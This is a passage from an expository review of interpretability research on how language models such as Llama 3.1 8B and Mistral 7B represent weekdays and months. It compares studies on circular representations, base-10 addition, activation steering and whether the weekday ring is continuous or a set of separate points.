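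Removing these 28 neurons more than halves the accuracy on weekday and month questions, though the model does nearly as well as before if it keeps them and loses the other 99.8% of the MLP. The model therefore uses the same neurons for calendar questions and plain sums. Accuracy without them is still well above guessing, so the model can also reach answers in other ways. One group of two neurons separates odd sums from even ones. When the researchers set both to zero, the answers just before and after the correct one became more probable.

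### Where the calendar circle comes in

The results of Engels and Feucht are consistent when we distinguish naming the day or month from adding to it. At the word "August", the early layers represent the month by its place on the circle. Around layers 15 to 18, attention brings the interval and then the month to the final token. The MLP in layer 18 adds the interval, 6, to August's number, 8, on the number circles. Later layers turn 14 into February, and by layers 22 to 25 a circle of months is visible again.

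Engels and colleagues changed the first step of this sequence. If the point for August moves to October's place, the sum becomes 16 and the answer becomes April. The intervention therefore works without any rotation around the month circle. Their edits stopped working at about the layers where Feucht and colleagues found the information moving to the final token, which also fits this sequence. The circle of answers in Mistral's layer 25 resembles the late circle in Llama, which appears after the addition.

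Nobody has shown how Llama-3.1-8B gets from August's position on the circle to the number 8. The model's representation of "August" could also encode that number in directions outside the circle's plane, and the model might normally use those. In Llama 3 8B, intervening on the plane alone was enough to redirect the answer, which suggests that later layers can recover the month's number from it. But Llama 3 8B is an earlier version of the model, and the two research groups used different prompts.

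Gupta and colleagues cite Feucht's study as evidence that a model can represent a concept on a circle without using the circle for the computation. This is true of the addition, but it would be too strong a claim about the whole answer, because moving the point on the circle changes the result.

Circles in late layers need separate treatment because they may represent the answer instead of the question. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moved activations along curves through the weekdays and months in Llama 3.1 8B, and Gupta and colleagues note that it did so at layer 28. The model has finished adding by then, so a smooth change in its answers is weak evidence of how it calculated them.

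### Why the accuracies differ

Llama 3 8B was almost perfect on months and mediocre on weekdays in Engels's study, while Llama-3.1-8B did better on weekdays than on months in Feucht's. The two studies used different model versions and prompt wording. Feucht and colleagues asked "What month is six months after August?" in a question-and-answer format, instead of giving the model a sentence to finish.

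A third study, Haim and McNamee's *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), helps to separate these causes. They used nearly the same prompts as Engels and colleagues and also considered only the scores for the days or months.

| Model | Study | Months | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Engels and colleagues | 99% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Haim and McNamee | 95% | 86% |
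| Llama 3.1 8B | Feucht and colleagues | 82% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | Engels and colleagues | 87% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Haim and McNamee | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Haim and McNamee | 70% | 77% |

Weekday accuracy rises from 59% in Llama 3 to 86% in Llama 3.1 with almost the same prompt, so the newer version probably accounts for most of that difference. Month accuracy falls from 95% to 82% when the same model is given Feucht's wording. Feucht and colleagues found that wording had much larger effects in their own tests. Llama-3.1-8B got only 41% of weekday questions right when the questions were about a deadline, and 19% of month questions when they were about when a pregnant woman would give birth.

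These percentages cover intervals of at most one full cycle. Feucht and colleagues also asked about intervals of up to two cycles, which lowered accuracy to 65% for months and 71% for weekdays. In this larger set, the model answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when it was more than 12. They argue that a model rotating around a circle would do equally well on both kinds.

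This argument is weaker than the evidence from their swaps, because questions that wrap around also tend to have longer intervals. Their totals imply that, within a single cycle, Llama correctly answered about 67% of the month questions that wrap around and all of the others. The gap was small for weekdays, at 89% and 95%. With Engels's prompts, Llama 3 8B missed 1 of the 78 month questions that wrap around. Mistral got 83% of those right and 91% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These models therefore do not always have trouble with wrapping, and accuracy alone does not reveal which method they use.

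### Noise in the dates

Tiblias and colleagues instead damaged the calendar shapes in Llama-3.2-3B to test whether the model uses them. They added random noise to the activation at the last token of each date, but only in the few directions where their method had found the best-fitting shape. The prompts asked who did something first, or who did it in a given season or at a given time of day.

Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, even when the noise covered only two directions. The same kind of noise in random directions had no detectable effect unless it covered about a hundred or more of them. The shape at the end of the prompt also became disordered, although later layers recovered a rough version of it.

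The model evidently needs the information in those directions, but the test does not show that the information has to lie on a circle. An activation has thousands of dimensions, and two random directions contain almost no information about the date. Adding noise to any directions that do contain the date would disrupt the model more than adding it to random ones, whether the dates form a circle, a line or clusters. A better control would add noise to other directions that identify the date equally well.

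The questions also do not involve modular addition. To find who did something first, a model has to order the dates from January to December. A circle is poorly suited to this because it puts 31 December next to 1 January. The experiment covers one model and three kinds of question, all with noise in the first layer. Noise in later layers had a weaker effect, perhaps because the model had already copied the date elsewhere.

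Tiblias and colleagues also report that models answer more accurately when the best shape fits better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.51 and a Pearson correlation of 0.56. This held only in the three tuned Llama models, the ones that scored above chance. The reported p-values correspond to 21 data points, seven kinds of question for each of three models.

Most of those points have nothing to do with circles, and the kinds of question differ in more than how good the shape is. Season questions have only four labels, so a good fit is easy, and the models also answer them fairly well. Clock-time questions have poor fits and low accuracy. A few contrasts like this could produce the correlation even if better shapes don't cause better answers. For the dates alone, the tuned Llamas with 3 and 8 billion parameters fit a circle almost equally well, yet one answers 81% of the questions correctly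 and the other 39%.

### Do other families add in base 10?

No one appears to have tested Feucht's mechanism for months or weekdays outside Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues say they cannot assume it applies to other models. They also leave out questions about counting backwards or the distance between two months, which a model might handle differently.

Other model families do have the parts, including the waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 that Fu and colleagues found. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found a separate circle for each digit of a number in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Moving a digit five places around its circle often changed the number to match, so the digit circles affect what these models compute.

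In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied plain sums in three mid-sized models, including the older open model GPT-J. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, a line combined with several circles, and proposed that the models add by combining angles on it. The helix also affected the answers to modular arithmetic problems. These studies make it plausible that other models use base-10 addition for dates, but they don't show that a model with the components for it uses them for months.

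Haim and McNamee provide the broadest comparison of calendar questions, covering Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They shifted the activation at the starting month by the average difference between the activations for two months. This changed the answer when they applied it in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. Shifting the activation at the final token from one answer towards another worked in the last third. The pattern was the same for weekdays and for hours on a 12-hour clock. All three families therefore move from the question to the answer in a similar order. However, these shifts do not show which calculation happens in between, and they were not limited to the plane of a circle.

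The explanation based on shared use depends on which use the models share. There is good evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B both take the starting day or month from a circle, but seven points equally far from one another would identify a day just as well. The advantage of a circle is that rotation makes modular addition easy. In the one language model where researchers have traced the addition, the model does not use the calendar circle to add.

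Testing Mistral would help whatever the result. If it rotates around the month circle while Llama adds ordinary numbers, the two models have similar circles but calculate differently. If Mistral also adds in base 10, the models share a calculation that doesn't take place on the circle. The conversion of 14 into February, which Feucht and colleagues did not analyse, could still favour a calendar circle.

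The swap into plain sums would be a good first test. If the model adds, two months after January and six months after September should come out as 3 and 15, but if it rotates, they should be indistinguishable. The test would work even in a model such as Gemma 2 2B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, because 3 and 15 begin with different digits.

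## Is the shape a continuous circle or a set of separate points?

If Llama and Mistral both hold the seven weekdays in calendar order, a smooth closed curve drawn through each model's points will look much the same, so the similarity of the curves is not extra evidence that the models match. Gupta and colleagues draw their curves with a periodic cubic spline, a standard way of joining points smoothly, and place the days at equal intervals along it. Every position on such a curve is a weighted sum of the seven points, with the same weights for every model, so the curves match whenever the points do. Two models could agree on all seven days and still differ in what effect, if any, the positions between Monday and Tuesday have.

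A ring could be a continuous circle or a set of separate points arranged around one. In the theory of Modell and colleagues, a concept with seven values gives seven separate points, while a concept with a continuous cycle of values gives a loop. Gupta and colleagues would call the weekday ring continuous only if ordinary text produced activations between the days and those activations affected the output as an in-between value would.

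### Early Monday and late Monday

Engels and colleagues' plots showed the days at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. To test whether Mistral 7B could represent anything between these points, they gave it phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the first two principal components of the plain weekday names. The very early version of each day lay towards the day before, and the very late version towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

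One would expect this if the angle represented time within the week. But the evidence is a plot, with no comparison to phrases unrelated to time, and it does not show that Mistral uses the shift.

The circular interventions by Engels and colleagues don't settle whether the shape is a continuous circle or a set of separate points. When they moved the point off the circle, they recorded only which day scored highest at each position. A map of the highest-scoring days divides into wedges whether the change from one day to the next is gradual or abrupt.

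### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues made a fuller case for continuity in May 2026, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the layer 28 activation at the last token, just before the model answers. They averaged the activations by correct answer, rather than by starting day, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

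They fitted a second curve to the model's behaviour, meaning the probabilities it gives to the seven days as the next word, plus an eighth category for everything else. The distance between two such sets of probabilities, p and q, is the Hellinger distance:

d = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²).

The measure is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The average outputs also form a ring in calendar order, because Llama puts most of the probability on one day and most of the rest on the days next to it.

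Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the behaviour curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less strongly, at 0.89 and 0.53.

The 0.99 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two loops that visit seven days in the same order at roughly even intervals will correlate strongly, whatever lies between the days. For example, distances between days along an even ring correlate at 0.98 with those along the uneven ring used earlier to illustrate similarity measures, which has gaps from 45° to 60°. Wurgaft and colleagues also included positions between the days, but they took these from the fitted curves, not from anything the model had produced.

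Their interventions are better evidence. For every ordered pair of weekdays, they moved the activation from one day's average to the other's in 50 steps, once along the curve and once in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability passed steadily from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day.

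To put a number on this, they measured how far the outputs strayed from the behaviour curve over the whole path.

| Path | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 |

The comparison is slightly biased towards the curve, because the straight-line version replaced the entire activation, while the curved version replaced only the part within 64 principal components.

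They also ran the experiment backwards, choosing a path along the behaviour curve and searching for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The search ended near the activation curve, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. So at layer 28, the activations that give a natural-looking mixture of neighbouring days lie near the ring.

The jumps suggest that the output depends on more than position in the circle's plane. In that plane, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is closer to Tuesday and Wednesday than to either end. If the output followed the nearest day in the plane, the straight path would have passed through Tuesday and Wednesday too. The dimensions outside the plane, where the days are more nearly equidistant, probably also affect the output.

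### Smooth output from separate things

A smooth change in output may not show that the shape is continuous, because a path fitted through separate items in the right order can evidently produce one too. Wurgaft and colleagues obtained equally good results with the alphabet, whose letters are separate items. Distances along the two curves for the letters C to Z correlated at 0.999, and steering along the activation curve took the model through the letters in order.

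Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the team's own plain-language account of the work, describes seven clusters arranged in a circle and a path fitted to them, which is compatible with a set of separate points.

An experiment with fruit raises the same doubt. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) blended the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and asked Llama 3 whether the result was red. The answer moved smoothly from yes to no. When asked for the most common colour, the model answered "green" for blends in the middle. The paper concludes that models assign meaning to points between words. That meaning would be strange, since no text describes a fruit between an apple and a banana, and the model may have answered "green" because apples and unripe bananas are both often green.

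### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues (October 2026) studied how strongly small changes to a model's activations affect its later layers. Earlier research had found that ordinary activations tend to sit on plateaus, where such changes have little effect, with steep boundaries between them. If the weekdays are separate states, a path around the ring should cross seven plateaus.

In their sentence templates, which require no date arithmetic, they changed the activation at the weekday in layer 2 to

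x = a + σ(u) − c.

Here a is the original activation, c is the average activation for the day in the sentence, and σ(u) is the point at position u on the fitted curve. As u moved around Llama's ring at a constant speed, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, like a staircase. This difference grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

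Next they measured sensitivity directly. They made tiny changes in layer 2, at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre of the ring, and measured the effect on the activation at the end of the sentence, seven-eighths of the way through the network. Llama had seven regions of low sensitivity, each centred on a weekday. The regions stretched inwards and outwards from the ring, hence the "spokes" in the paper's title.

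The table shows how many times as sensitive each model is between the days as at them. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the days' space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

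When the change follows the ring, all three models react more strongly between the days. In Llama and Mistral the pattern also appears in the other directions, but is modest there. GPT-2 XL has only a weak version along the ring and none in the other directions. All three models have their seven points in calendar order, so comparing only the points would miss this difference. The case for seven plateaus is much weaker in GPT-2 XL, though the result doesn't show that its ring is continuous.

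A good part of the stepped pattern, but not all of it, comes from the output vocabulary, which has words for Monday and Tuesday but none for anything in between. When Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens from Llama's output and measured again, the effect shrank substantially, but the seven peaks remained. The peaks also appeared in random sets of 14 tokens.

### Does the layer or the prompt explain the disagreement?

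Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering the starting day at layer 2 again produced a stepwise response, and steering the answer at layer 28 produced a smooth one, so both findings hold on the same prompts. However, the two experiments differ in token as well as layer. The first steers at the word "Monday" in the question, and the second steers at the position where the answer is forming.

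Gupta and colleagues argue that this close to the output, the model turns activations into word scores fairly directly, so blending the activations for two answers blends their probabilities, whether or not the blend means anything. I find no good answer to this argument in the smooth steering results.

The steps from early steering aren't conclusive either. Later layers could turn a graded position at layer 2 into a choice among seven days, so a continuous ring could also produce steps. The high sensitivity between days might also be an artifact of the spline, if the spline strays from where natural activations would lie. Finding text that puts activations between the days would help settle the question.

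### Clock times, weather and doubt

Time of day is the obvious candidate for filling the gaps between weekdays. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences like "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and all seven days. The model clearly represents the hour, but 99.8% of the variation among the averages for each hour lies outside the plane of the weekdays.

The shift that Engels and colleagues had reported did appear within the plane. Early hours moved a day's point towards the previous day, and late hours moved it towards the next, by at most 6.3°. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, so a time near midnight would have to move the point by 22° to 30° to reach the boundary between two days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

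They then tested whether Llama uses the shift. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day and calculated the expected hour from the model's predictions. The expected hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. Moving the activation the same distance off the ring, along the direction that separates late from early, made the expected hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

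This is strong evidence that Llama does not store the time of day in the weekday angle, but weaker evidence against the original finding, which came from Mistral. For the other two models, Gupta and colleagues report only sensitivity results, so it would be useful to repeat the clock-time test in Mistral.

Uncertainty between two days might also place a model's activation between those days on the ring. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly the wording favoured each day, and read Llama's activation at the full stop. As the wording became more even, the points moved towards the centre along one day's spoke rather than around the ring, and their average distance from the centre fell by 21% to 27%. When the prompt favoured the other day, most points lay along that day's spoke instead.

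Distance from the centre therefore seems to vary continuously with confidence, even if the angle does not vary continuously with time. The result is clearest for days two or three steps apart. The gap matters most for neighbouring days, but their spokes are too close together for the groups to separate cleanly.

### Weekdays in web text

Gupta and colleagues also looked for in-between activations without deciding beforehand what those activations might mean. Their web excerpts were each 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They used 16,879 of them to find the plane of the ring and examined the other 32,799.

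The points form seven clusters once the shift that all seven days share is subtracted. Before that, each day's points have a scatter of 0.65 of the ring's radius, and the averages for neighbouring days are only 0.90 apart, so the points appear to fill the gaps. Most of this scatter comes from the shared shift. Subtracting the shift, which would not remove a rotation around the ring, reduces the scatter to 0.23. If the remaining scatter is equal in all directions, it amounts to about 9° around the ring, compared with roughly 26° from a day to the midpoint of a gap.

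However, the test's excerpts stop at the weekday, so they contain few of the phrases most likely to produce a point between two days. English usually puts the time of day after the weekday, as in "Monday morning", and in a model that reads from left to right, "morning" cannot affect the activation at "Monday".

### Months, hours and hues

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their ring of weekdays is especially likely to look discrete because weekday names are separate words for separate things. Other cycles have values between their named points.

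Months are a good example because 25 March is closer to April than 5 March is. The circles that Tiblias and colleagues fitted to dates don't settle the question, because their score cannot distinguish 365 positions from 12. If a model put all the dates in each month at the same point, with the 12 points evenly spaced around a perfect circle, the fit would score about 4.5. The best score for dates in any of their eight models was 3.27. A better test would check whether the angle increases with the date within a single month, so that 31 January ends up next to 1 February.

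Clock times also have values in between, but the evidence that they form a circle is weak. Using only whole hours would leave no values in between, as with weekdays.

Hue varies continuously, and the halfway point between red and yellow has its own name, so a model steered there should answer "orange" rather than split its probability between "red" and "yellow". Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B between averages for different colours and report that the colour names it predicted changed smoothly and predictably. They did the same for temperatures and for neighbouring weekdays. They are cautious about calling these shapes manifolds, the mathematical term for smooth curves and surfaces, and describe their use of the word as "partly hope".

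The values of a continuous concept can still cluster around words. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that hues form a closed loop in models that take images as well as text. The loop is continuous but unevenly spaced. The hues that English speakers call green sit close together on it, so the spacing follows the colour names as well as the colours. Gupta and colleagues leave colour to future work, but their sensitivity test would suit it well. If plateaus appeared at "green" and "blue", even though there are real shades between them, then plateaus alone could not show that a concept is discrete.
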